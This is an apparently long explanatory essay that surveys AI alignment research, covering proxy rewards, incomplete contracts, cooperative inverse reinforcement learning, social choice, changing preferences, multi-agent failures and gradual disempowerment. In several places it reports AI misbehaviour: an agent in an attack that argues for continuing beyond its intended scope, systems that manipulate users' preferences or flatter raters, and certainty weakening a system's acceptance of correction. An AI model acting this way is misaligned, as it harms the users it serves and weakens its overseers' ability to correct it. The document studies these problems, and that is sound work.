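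The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each step, the person rewards whichever attributes would add most value for the resources they use. At q = 3, one more unit spent on seeing patients adds 0.27 to true value and subtracts 0.20 through lost continuity, so the manager rewards q. At q = 5, shifting resources either way adds no value, and the manager switches the system off with the clinic at its best. This outcome is guaranteed only if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them alter its reward. If the system might waste resources without limit, the safest policy is to turn it off at once. The manager also has to know how much continuity is worth, which is information the original proxy lacked. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss a blunter precaution, limiting how hard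 a system optimises.

Today's language models fit the theorem only in part. Developers train them on a vast amount of human text and then adjust them with human ratings of their replies (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), rather than writing a short list of attributes. A rater can react to anything noticeable in a reply, including rudeness or a dangerous suggestion, so less is left out than in the proof. But raters give no weight to what they cannot see, such as whether medical advice still looks good a year later. Großmann cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of a learned reward first improved performance on a more reliable standard and then reduced it. The clinic's true value rises and falls in the same way. The study is evidence for this pattern, but not for unlimited losses.

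### Contracts have gaps too

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward with an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Economists and lawyers have known for decades that such contracts are usually impossible to write. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

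Contracts have gaps because people cannot foresee everything, because drafting takes time and money, and because a court cannot enforce a term that depends on facts nobody can observe or describe. Sometimes both sides leave a gap on purpose, expecting to know more later. AI designers leave rewards incomplete for much the same reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

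Research on pay suggests that a strong reward for one goal can do harm when other goals are hard to measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school may do better with a fixed salary. Even a more accurate measure of one goal can make the overall result worse. Similarly, a clinic that cannot measure continuity of care may get better results from an AI system with a weak reward for patients seen, or none, than from one with a strong reward.

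Most contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with an example that Amodei and other researchers posed in 2016. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later somebody puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract covered only boxes would walk round the vase, because she knows that a court or her employer would treat careful handling as part of the deal. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

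To fill the gaps, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want systems that can work out what the surrounding community would say about a new case. They consider loading a society's norms into a machine as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right treatment of the vase varies too much. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares if the vase breaks, unless it is sacred and the patients believe this will anger the gods.

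Language models have made that remedy look much more feasible than it did in 2018. Broad human text includes many descriptions of what people consider careless, so a model trained on it can often supply an unstated term such as "don't break the vase". But the human worker also has reasons to comply, and training on text about norms does not provide them. One of the agents in the Hugging Face attack knew what its makers wanted but still argued for continuing. Großmann quotes the agent, which reasoned that the attack was outside its intended scope and then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

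### Machines that learn the objective

If nobody can write a complete objective, a machine might start unsure of its objective and learn it from people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Only the human knows the true reward, and the robot starts with probabilities for what it might be. Both receive the human's reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning. The robot learns to help the human get what they want without coming to want it too. For example, if it sees somebody reach for coffee every morning, it learns to bring that person coffee.

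The paper uses an example with paperclips and staples. The human first makes two items to show the robot what she values. The robot can then make either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Acting alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees her make two paperclips, and assumes she is doing what is best for herself, learns only that she prefers paperclips. If it began by treating every strength of preference as equally likely, it now estimates a paperclip's value at 0.75 and makes 90 of them. They are worth 46.8 to her, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. If she demonstrated one of each instead, she would give up 0.04 and gain 3.2. Good teaching therefore differs from normal behaviour, and a system that only watches people will sometimes learn the wrong thing.

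A system that is unsure what people want also has a reason to accept correction, because the correction contains information about their preferences. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, argued for such systems in his book for general readers, *Human Compatible* (2019).

The game assumes a single human who knows exactly what she wants and never changes her mind. But the bus driver who asks for more sleeping tablets may not know whether he wants sleep whatever the harm or a gradual return to health. The game also assumes that the human and the robot start with the same list of possible rewards and assign them the same probabilities. If continuity of care isn't on the clinic's list, the robot can't learn to value it by watching patients, so the omission that made the proxy fail can make the learner fail too. And as the robot becomes more certain, it has less incentive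 to accept correction, even if its belief is false.

Solving the game is hard even when the assumptions hold. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a faster method and tests it on a cooking task in which the robot must infer which recipe the human is making. According to the paper, the problem is still far from solved in the real world. Language models follow a looser version of the idea. They learn from human ratings and can ask what a user means, but RLHF does not require them to keep explicit probabilities about what people want, so the argument that an uncertain system will accept correction does not automatically apply to them.

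### Many people and one objective

A clinic's patients do not all want the same thing. Suppose three of them must agree on how to spend a grant, and each scores every option out of 10.

| Patient | Evening appointments | Home visits | Sleep clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Cara | 9 | 0 | 10 |

Ann and Cara prefer evening appointments to home visits. Ann and Ben prefer home visits to a sleep clinic. Ben and Cara prefer a sleep clinic to evening appointments. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, so whichever option is chosen, two of the three patients would prefer the same alternative.

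Suppose a voting rule must turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. It must also respect unanimous preferences and rank any two options based only on how people rank those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, which copies one voter's ranking and ignores everyone else's, always meets these demands.

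Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which show what people prefer but not by how much. If the patients' points count, evening appointments win with 19, ahead of home visits with 16 and the sleep clinic with 12. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) accepts that AI systems may escape the theorem because they need not assume that different people's preferences can't be compared. But the points are useful only if 10 from Ann means as much as 10 from Ben, and somebody has to judge whether it does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a similar conclusion from Arrow's work, arguing that a society cannot derive a coherent standard of welfare from people's opinions of their own well-being alone. It also has to decide together which values to pursue, and some people will disagree with the decision.

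Developers make such decisions when they combine many people's ratings into one learned reward. Because that reward gives each reply a single number, it cannot reproduce the circle in the patients' majority preferences and must contradict at least one of the three majorities. Großmann cites Ge and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that standard methods of combining preferences into rewards can violate basic rules of consistency.

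Eckersley thinks the greater difficulty comes from conflicts among principles, which can trouble even one thoughtful person. His examples come from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Suppose a million people have very good lives, at a welfare level of 100. Raising them to 101 and adding a billion people whose lives are barely worth living, at level 1, seems no worse, since the original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. Putting all 1.001 billion people at level 2 seems at least as good, because it removes the inequality and raises the total. Putting them all at level 3 is clearly better still. But most people think a world of a million excellent lives is at least as good as one in which everybody's life is barely worth living. That contradicts the earlier judgements, which together imply that the world at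 level 3 is better than the original one.

A utility function ranks every outcome, so it must violate at least one of those four judgements. Eckersley argues that learning the function from people does not help, because their answers to a series of comparisons contain the same conflict. He recommends that systems making high-stakes decisions leave some comparisons undecided. In a circle of four judgements, a system has to leave at least two undecided, since any three would settle the fourth. If it assigns probabilities instead, the four chances of violation must add up to at least 1, because at least one judgement has to fail. At least one judgement therefore has a chance of 1/4 or more of being violated. For a circle of n judgements, the bound is 1/n.

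This remedy lets a system represent moral conflict more accurately, but the system still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person or choose at random, and he admits that none of these is ideal. A system that schedules appointments can ask a person, but one that allocates scarce intensive-care beds may not have time, and doing nothing would also affect which patients get a bed.

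Eckersley's theorem is a stronger argument against a perfect objective than against useful AI. A system that schedules a clinic's appointments does not normally choose between a population of a million and one of a billion. Eckersley replies that smaller versions of these conflicts already occur when hospitals divide doctors' time or public agencies put a price on saving a life. He conjectures that freedom, fairness and other goals produce similar contradictions. That seems plausible, but a ward can reduce deaths from sepsis without an objective that ranks every possible world.

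### Principles from a fair process

In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) return to Gabriel's idea of choosing principles fairly. They argue that following users' intentions, or being "helpful, honest and harmless", is not enough to determine what a system should do when its actions affect several parties, or to justify its behaviour to all of them. They propose that AI should follow principles chosen through fair processes, and that these should vary with the context. The bus driver's clinic might let patients, staff and passengers' representatives decide when the system may warn an employer about a dangerous level of medication. A driver who disliked the decision could at least see how the group had reached it.

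Großmann agrees that a fair process is more plausible than a single correct system of values, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. The objection is right but less damaging than it sounds, because people who disagree about abortion or taxes often accept the same elections and courts. A fair process can produce a decision that people accept without completely ranking everything they value. But Arrow's theorem still applies if the process simply votes on principles, since the majority preferences of Ann, Ben and Cara could form a cycle over principles as easily as over home visits. The process then needs a further rule, such as a chair's casting vote or a fixed order of votes, and that rule will affect the result.

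Training methods do not yet provide the fairness that Gabriel and Keeling want. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles. They argue that where reasonable people disagree about morality, none of these methods gives enough reason to believe that a model's answers are right or makes those answers politically legitimate.

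Even principles that everyone accepts leave a great deal undecided. For example, a medical chatbot may be meant both to be truthful and to reduce patients' anxiety. When a patient asks about a worrying scan, the annotators who rate the chatbot's replies have to decide which principle matters more. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this freedom "alignment discretion" and compares annotators with judges, who also apply abstract rules to particular cases. It measures discretion in two widely used collections of ratings and argues that present methods allow too much of it with too little scrutiny. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) points to evidence that in a substantial share of such ratings the principles conflict or favour neither reply, so the annotators' own judgement determines what the model learns from them.

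Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expected outside institutions to fill the gaps in an AI system's reward, as courts fill the gaps in contracts. Annotators now fill many of these gaps. A court hears both sides and gives reasons that a higher court can reject. A patient who receives a misleadingly cheerful answer has no such way to appeal against the ratings that shaped it. Developers could publish their annotators' reasons and let outsiders challenge them, which would bring training closer to the process that Gabriel and Keeling describe but make ratings slower and more expensive.

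### Preferences that the system changes

A fair process, like the learning game, relies on people's wishes, which AI systems can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Her wishes conflict, and the assistant has to decide which to follow. An assistant that learned to maximise her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health until she was content to eat badly.

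Carroll, Russell and colleagues extend the usual mathematics of decision-making so that a person's reward can change over time and depend on the system's actions. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure at +100. His ratings total 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so a system that maximizes their sum over three or more steps will convert him. No policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob and the converted one.

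The numbers that describe Bob could also describe a pupil who hates mathematics lessons and later becomes glad of them. Most people would side with the pupil's later self, even if they side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone cannot always show which influence is good. They compare eight possible objectives and find a serious weakness in each.

| What counts as success | Attraction | Weakness |
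|---|---|---|
| What the person wants at each moment | Respects the person living through that moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| What the person wants at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Gives the system free rein to shape the final judgement |
| What the person wanted at the start | Seems to remove the reason to change their wishes | Can lock in early mistakes |
| What the person would have come to want without the system | Allows for natural change | Gives up on helping people improve on that natural change, and can still reward harmful influence |
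| What the person wants at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | Rules out manipulation | Often permits only inaction |
| What the person wants at the next step only | Prevents long-term manipulation | Limits what the system can do, and still rewards clickbait |
| One set of wishes chosen as correct | Gives a definite target | Requires somebody to choose it, and may still push the person away from it |
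| Something that every possible version of the person prefers to having no system | Avoids choosing between versions | May permit only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues show that the third row is unsafe, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he is miserable. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his wishes, it will keep him one, and make him one again if he changes his mind.

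The last row is the paper's own proposal, which allows a system to influence people as long as no version of them would rather be without that influence. A reading tutor might pass this test, but in Bob's case only leaving him alone passes. The test is so cautious that it would also rule out many worthwhile changes, because some possible version of the person objects.

These examples are deliberately simple, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict in Bob's case depends on the numbers they chose. The connection with language models is also loose. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF with the second row because raters judge a reply after reading it, so a model can earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information. But comparing two short replies is unlikely to change a rater much. The danger should be greater for an assistant trained over months of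 conversation with the same user, such as a companion chatbot. Making the system look only one step ahead does not reliably prevent harm, since clickbait attracts attention immediately but reduces trust later. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons in its recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count. They think AI might make similarly acceptable compromises even if no choice is provably best. In the claim that a correct objective leads to benefit, "correct" is therefore sometimes ambiguous until somebody decides which version of the person to serve.

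### Checking what a system has learned

Even if people agree on an objective and write it down well, they still need to know whether a trained system follows it. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that no general method can check this for every system and every possible input. For some types of network the check may take an impractically long time, and for the most general types no procedure can always give the right answer. Nor can a finite number of tests settle the matter when the possible inputs are unlimited. These results describe the worst case, and Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. For example, a system that may choose only from a list of approved appointment times is much easier to check than one that can send any message to anyone.

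Razeghi warns that auditing a model on a fixed collection of stored replies can miss failures that appear only in use, because the model's replies to real users can differ from those in the collection. An auditor who samples the clinic chatbot's actual conversations is more likely to learn how it balances truth against comfort.

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that even a perfectly specified objective is not enough if people cannot monitor or verify what the system does. He borrows the point from economics, where an employer and a worker with identical goals can still get a bad result because one knows something the other does not. For example, a clinic's system might cancel the right appointments for reasons the staff cannot see, and a receptionist who thinks it has made a mistake might rebook them all.

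## How AI systems that each serve their owner can harm society

An owner who can check everything an AI system does may still have no reason to object when it helps them at someone else's expense. For example, AI assistants could jam a city's booking system while each does exactly what its owner wants. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment with an operator's goals from social alignment, which takes into account the welfare of everyone a system affects. They note that writers on alignment often conflate the two.

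In one example, a man called Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network so that people will use it more, and this increases political polarisation. If the result dismays Mark, the system lacks direct alignment, because he left something he cared about out of its objective. If he learns of the polarisation and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is social. The software and its effects are the same in both cases, but a better method for learning Mark's goals would fix only the first failure.

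Social alignment requires a system to give harm to other people the weight that society would give it, so a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces a few jobs may be worth having. Arrow's theorem makes a complete social ranking of outcomes hard to obtain, so Korinek and Balwit use a partial one. If nearly everyone agrees that A is better than both B and C, but people disagree about B and C, a socially aligned system chooses A when it can and may otherwise choose either. A partial ranking is much easier to write down than a full account of human values, but it leaves the most disputed questions open. A directly aligned system could also be socially aligned if its operator cared about everyone equally, but Korinek and Balwit warn that such an operator would become a dictator if they were wrong about what society wanted.

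### Three firms and a finer net

Three fishing firms share a bay, and each has an AI adviser whose objective is its owner's profit. Each adviser finds that a finer net would raise its owner's profit by 3 this year and cost each of the other two firms 2 in lost catch.

| Other firms using the finer net | Owner's result with the old net | Owner's result with the finer net |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
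| One | −2 | 1 |
| Both | −4 | −1 |

The finer net is better by 3 in every row, so every AI correctly recommends it. All three firms buy one, and each ends at 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, whereas each would have had 0 with the old nets. None of the AIs miscalculated, yet three less capable AIs that never noticed the finer net would have left their owners better off.

A tax can change the advice without changing any AI's objective. Each finer net costs the other firms a total of 4, so a tax of 4 turns the owner's gain of 3 into a loss of 1, and the advisers now recommend the old net. Any tax above 3 would have this effect, but a tax of 4 equals the damage, so a firm that would gain more than the damage, say 5, would still buy the net.

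A ban works if breaking it costs more than 3 on average. With a fine of 10 and a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the average cost is only 2, and an AI that considers only profit will advise its owner to cheat. If inspectors catch half the cheaters, the average cost rises to 5 and the AI will advise its owner to comply.

The firms could instead agree to keep the old nets. A promise alone would leave each firm with a reason to cheat, because a firm that breaks it while the others comply earns 3 and leaves them at −2. A contract with a penalty above 3 would hold. A promise might also hold if the firms expect to share the bay indefinitely and one firm's cheating would end the agreement for good. The cheating firm would gain 3 in the first year and lose 1 in every later year, so by the fourth year after cheating it would be worse off. An adviser would still recommend cheating if it were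 told to maximise this year's profit, but not if it looked further ahead.

Agreements between firms can hurt everyone else. If firms match one another's price cuts, they lose profit but their customers gain, and an agreement to stop cutting prices would be a cartel. Korinek and Balwit make a related argument that when two corporations have competing AI systems, harm to a competitor is not social misalignment if the competition is lawful and benefits consumers. The firms' losses are a social failure only if they exceed what everyone else gains.

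Firms and customers also react to one another, which makes the result harder to foresee. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people cannot get dinner, even though there are empty tables in fully booked restaurants.

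The story is invented, but it illustrates a problem with testing. Developers usually train and test a system as if the world responded to its actions according to fixed rules. Once the system is in use, people and other systems adapt to it and those rules change, so a good test score may not predict what happens. Trivedi and colleagues expect the problem to grow as systems become more capable, because the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour.

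### Does alignment carry over to a group?

For direct alignment, the example of the fishing firms confirms Großmann's claim that "alignment does not compose", meaning that individually aligned systems may not be aligned as a group. Each AI serves its owner faithfully, but together they leave every owner worse off. This one case is enough to show that direct alignment does not guarantee a beneficial outcome.

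Social alignment gives a better result in the bay. If each AI counted all three firms' results equally, a finer net would score 3 − 4 = −1, and none of them would recommend it. But a shared goal is not always enough. Suppose three clinics each have 10 patients who need a hospital bed tonight, and one hospital has 20 free beds while another has 10. The clinics' AI systems give equal weight to all 30 patients but cannot communicate, and each sends its patients to the larger hospital. Ten patients go without a bed while the smaller hospital's ten beds stay empty. A phone call or a standing rule about which clinic uses which hospital would have prevented this.

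Großmann argues that even if developers align a whole group of systems together, the group will still deal with other groups, people and institutions, so somebody has to establish alignment again at each level. He also describes how pieces of help that are each acceptable can add up to harm. A small gang of hackers might give up on a target because it runs on unfamiliar software. An AI system that explains the software and interprets its logs could make the attack possible without doing anything its makers forbid.

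It is therefore certain that alignment can fail to carry over from individual agents to groups, but much less certain how often it will. Großmann cites several experiments in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than their members' training would suggest, but he acknowledges that none of them shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned. He forecasts that such effects will become a major source of harm.

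### When better alignment does harm

Better alignment normally makes an AI system both safer and more useful to whoever controls it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, identifies two situations in which better alignment can make society worse off.

One way these systems can harm society is the bad principal problem, which arises only when the person who wants to do harm is the one the system obeys. For example, better alignment makes a surveillance system more useful to a dictator who controls it. It also removes a reason for him not to use it, because an unreliable system might cause an accident that hurts his own government. But if a terrorist asks a public chatbot for help with a weapon and the company behind it wants it to refuse, better alignment with the company makes refusal more likely.

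The other situation, the dangerous valley, can arise without malice. Suppose a developer would gain 10 from releasing an AI system, and society as a whole, including the developer, would gain 30. In a catastrophe, the developer would lose 50 and society would lose 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected result for the developer | Expected result for society | Does the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
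| 40% | 10 − 20 = −10 | 30 − 400 = −370 | No |
| 10% | 10 − 5 = 5 | 30 − 100 = −70 | Yes |
| 1% | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | 30 − 10 = 20 | Yes |

At a 40% risk, the system is too dangerous for even a selfish developer to release, so it harms no one. If alignment research cuts the risk to 10%, the developer releases the system, and society is worse off even though the system is four times safer. With these numbers, the valley is the range of risk between 20% and 3%, where the developer gains from release but society loses. Below 3%, society gains too.

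Making the developer pay for all the damage would stop it from releasing a system with a 10% risk. But since the developer receives only 10 of the 30 in benefits, it would also hold back a system with a 2% risk, even though releasing that system would leave society better off. The developer would also probably go bankrupt before it had paid for a catastrophe. Guest and colleagues prefer licences, which would let a regulator block releases that are too risky for society. They also want fewer organisations to be able to release dangerous systems, since one reckless developer could push everyone into the valley.

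Guest and colleagues make the argument in words and do not estimate how wide the valley is for any real system. They also assume that the developer knows the risk fairly accurately. An overconfident developer could enter the valley by mistake, or release the system at 40%. They still expect alignment research to be highly beneficial if governments and developers take precautions.

### From friendship to quarterly revenue

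A company can also get its goals wrong before anybody gives them to an AI system. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) describes how this happens on a social network. A user joins to find meaningful connection with other people. The recommendation system can't observe connection, so it measures engagement, such as clicks and time spent. The company tracks engagement as daily active users, and investors judge that by quarterly revenue. Each measure is a proxy for the one before it, and a week of compulsive scrolling may raise all three more than a week of real friendship would. Aligning the recommendation system perfectly with the company would only make it better at producing revenue.

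Edelman and colleagues call these levels a stack, though they accept that real institutions are not layered so neatly. Full-stack alignment is their term for simultaneously bringing AI systems and the institutions around them into line with what people value. They also blame two other problems. First, people may never get to express a shared goal, as when politicians argue about raising test scores and nobody asks whether schools should produce creative citizens. Second, laws take years or decades to change, while technology changes much faster.

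Their remedy is *thick models of value*, which record what people want in a richer form than a ranking of preferences or a list of written principles. A thick model would separate lasting values from addictions and fads, include a group's shared norms, and record why people hold their values. An assistant that used one might discover that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. If two groups disagreed about free speech, the model would include their reasons as well as their opposite rankings, and other people could debate those reasons.

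Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are mostly theoretical and that few working examples exist. A thick model would help Mark, the man with the recommendation system, if he did not know that his system was increasing polarisation. If he knew and carried on, the model would only give him a more detailed description of the harm. Edelman and colleagues also propose new markets and regulators, which may matter more than the models, because a company has little reason to act on its users' values unless its revenue depends on doing so or the law requires it.

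### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if no AI system rebels and nobody plots to seize power. A bus driver, for example, can threaten to strike or leave because his employer needs him to drive. Shops want his wages, and the government wants his taxes. If AI drives the bus for less money, he keeps his vote but loses his income and the bargaining power that came with the job. His employer may like him and still replace him, because a rival with driverless buses could charge lower fares.

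The argument has six steps, with different kinds of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want | Observation: consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and about 60% of its output goes to pay for labour |
| They do so partly because they need people | Historical interpretation: states that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to provide schools and political rights |
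| If AI replaces people, this pressure weakens | Economists have modelled the effect on wages; for the effect on governments, the support is an analogy with countries that live on oil |
| AI pursues existing bad incentives more effectively | Conjecture, extended from addictive recommendation systems |
| Loss of influence in one area spreads to others | Historical examples, such as the tobacco industry's use of its money to influence both laws and public attitudes |
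| People permanently lose control and may not survive | Conjecture |

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, chose and passed on most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading however much damage it did.

They describe a milder and a more severe result. In the milder one, the driver lives comfortably on a share of AI profits but has little influence on how the economy develops. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and he cannot afford necessities in what looks like a rich country. The milder result is a problem for anyone who measures benefit only by health and income, because by those measures he might be better off than when he drove a bus.

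The government could tax AI companies and pay the driver an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that a state that used to depend on his taxes would then have economic power over him. The danger is real, but dependence on the state does not always make people politically weak. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on public money and politicians compete for their votes, although governments in those countries still need other people's work.

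The later steps also depend on AI becoming a better and cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted AI progress as a shared assumption. A long pause in progress, or a lasting weakness in AI systems, would give people time to notice their loss of influence and respond.

### The intelligence curse

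*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten those in power, through votes or revolt. A government with enough oil needs its citizens' taxes less. Many countries rich in natural resources have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to spread that curse much more widely. For example, parents might still want human teachers, but a government funded by taxes from AI companies would have no financial reason to pay for schools.

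Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people will stop bringing in money draws on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In these simulations, wages collapse if machines eventually learn to do every task. In a simplified version that Kulveit and colleagues drew, wages rise first and then collapse before automation is complete. But if the share of tasks that only people can do falls sharply and then stops falling, wages drop and later recover. Whether wages collapse for good therefore depends on an assumption about technology that the simulations cannot test. The simulations also cover only wages, not whether a government would close its schools.

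Drago and Laine base their argument about governments on history, but the history is mixed, and resource income alone evidently does not leave a population badly off. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway, which Drago and Laine also count among the countries that live on resources, is one of the best places in the world to be poor.

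Eibl and Hertog think rulers decide how much to spend on welfare partly by asking what threatens their hold on power. This suggests that people can get schools and hospitals even from a ruler who doesn't need their taxes. But AI could remove the threat as well. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler with obedient machines would have less reason to worry about such a refusal or about the crowd. No oil state has had an army without people, so this part of the argument is untested.

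Drago and Laine suggest a warning sign that anyone can check, which is rich countries' growing dependence on taxes from AI companies. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries' dependence on taxes from AI companies rose towards Saudi Arabia's dependence on oil, their governments would depend much less on their citizens for money.

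### Bargaining, law and broad access

A good adviser would warn a fishing firm's owner that the other two firms were also being told to use the finer net, then draft an agreement for all three to sign. Each firm's payoff is −1 without the agreement and 0 with it, so each should be willing to pay up to 1 for it. In this small case, the problem is partly that the AI isn't capable enough, and a more capable AI could solve it with the same objective. The uses that Edelman and colleagues propose for thick models include systems that negotiate mutually beneficial deals.

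Bargaining is harder when the people who stand to lose have nothing to offer. A bus driver, for example, can threaten to stop work only while somebody needs him to drive. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that noticing the danger would be enough to stop it, because companies that gain from AI can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which helps them gain more. The tobacco industry did this for decades, but many governments eventually restricted smoking against its wishes, so the example shows only that organised money can delay a public response.

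The law already deals with many externalities. Governments tax pollution and limit fishing, and people can sue those who harm them. Korinek and Balwit point out that the rules that bind a company or a person also cover what they do with AI. For example, a civilian may not kill someone, and so may not program a robot to do it either. This gives AI systems a default level of social alignment if their operators obey the law and the systems obey their operators.

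However, new abilities can leave gaps in the law. When surveillance took a great deal of labour, governments reserved it for a few important suspects, so a law against watching everybody was unnecessary. With AI, mass surveillance takes much less labour, so such a law is now needed. Korinek and Balwit want some rules to apply directly to AI systems as well as to their operators. These rules can be easier to enforce. For example, a regulator can test a lending algorithm for bias more easily than the separate decisions of many loan officers.

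Law offers less protection when no authority has jurisdiction over everyone involved. If the three firms were three countries racing to build military AI, nobody could collect the tax. Großmann agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people and institutions mediate AI's effects, but he expects institutions to adapt to new incentives in ways that may create new risks.

In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) argues for spreading AI as widely as possible because he considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He wants several companies to compete, others to publish models that anyone can run, and people to use each other's AI systems as checks. He compares AI to the printing press. Pope Alexander VI demanded full control over printing in 1501 because it could spread evil books as well as useful ones, and Luther later used it to break the Church's monopoly.

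Broad access to capable AI is a good answer to a single bad principal, since a dictator is less dangerous when other people have capable AI too. But it conflicts with the advice of Guest and colleagues, who want to keep powerful models away from malicious people. They warn that somebody with a full copy of a model can make it serve their own purposes for a few hundred dollars. Naam expects attacks on software to get worse in the near term, but he thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage and need broad access to get there. He says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Guest and colleagues concede that restricting access to computing power might concentrate power. Much of the disagreement is about whether one very capable system in the wrong hands could do more damage than many defenders could prevent.

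Broad access helps the fishing firms less, because each already has a capable AI. If there were ten firms in the bay and each imposed the same cost of 2 on every other firm, every firm would end at 3 − 18 = −15, and all ten would have to sign any agreement. Having his own AI would not restore the bus driver's wages either. It could argue his case and find him every benefit he was entitled to, but the bus company could afford to run many more copies. Drago and Laine also want to put AI in the hands of ordinary people, along with more democratic institutions and technology that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. The driver would need that kind of work, or a share of the income from the driverless buses.

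## Whether good outcomes depend on values and empathy

Suppose the owner of a clinic tells its AI system to find lawful pretexts for dropping the patients who cost the most to treat. An obedient system would write the letters dropping them, while a system with good values of its own might refuse. A system with empathy might read a frightened patient's reply and want to help her.

These cases support different claims, though people who say that AI needs good values often treat them as one. Someone can believe that an obedient AI passes on its owner's values and still think the remedy is a better owner, or a law against dropping patients, rather than an AI with a conscience. An AI could also have excellent values without feeling anything for anyone.

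### What an obedient AI passes on

Commercial incentives favour obedient AI. A developer can easily collect examples of good emails or working code and pay people to rate new ones. Nobody has a similar collection for creating a just society, and few customers would pay for one. Most AI systems will therefore probably do what their users ask, within some limits against obvious harm. They would then serve dictators and other bad actors, but also ordinary people who have never thought about the harm they do.

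In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) argues that avoiding catastrophe is only part of making the future good. He estimates that humanity has about an 80% chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe, and that if it does, the future will be about 10% as good as the best feasible one.

| Case | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
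|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's illustration | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Survival becomes certain | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Survivors achieve the best feasible future | 80% | 100% | 80% |

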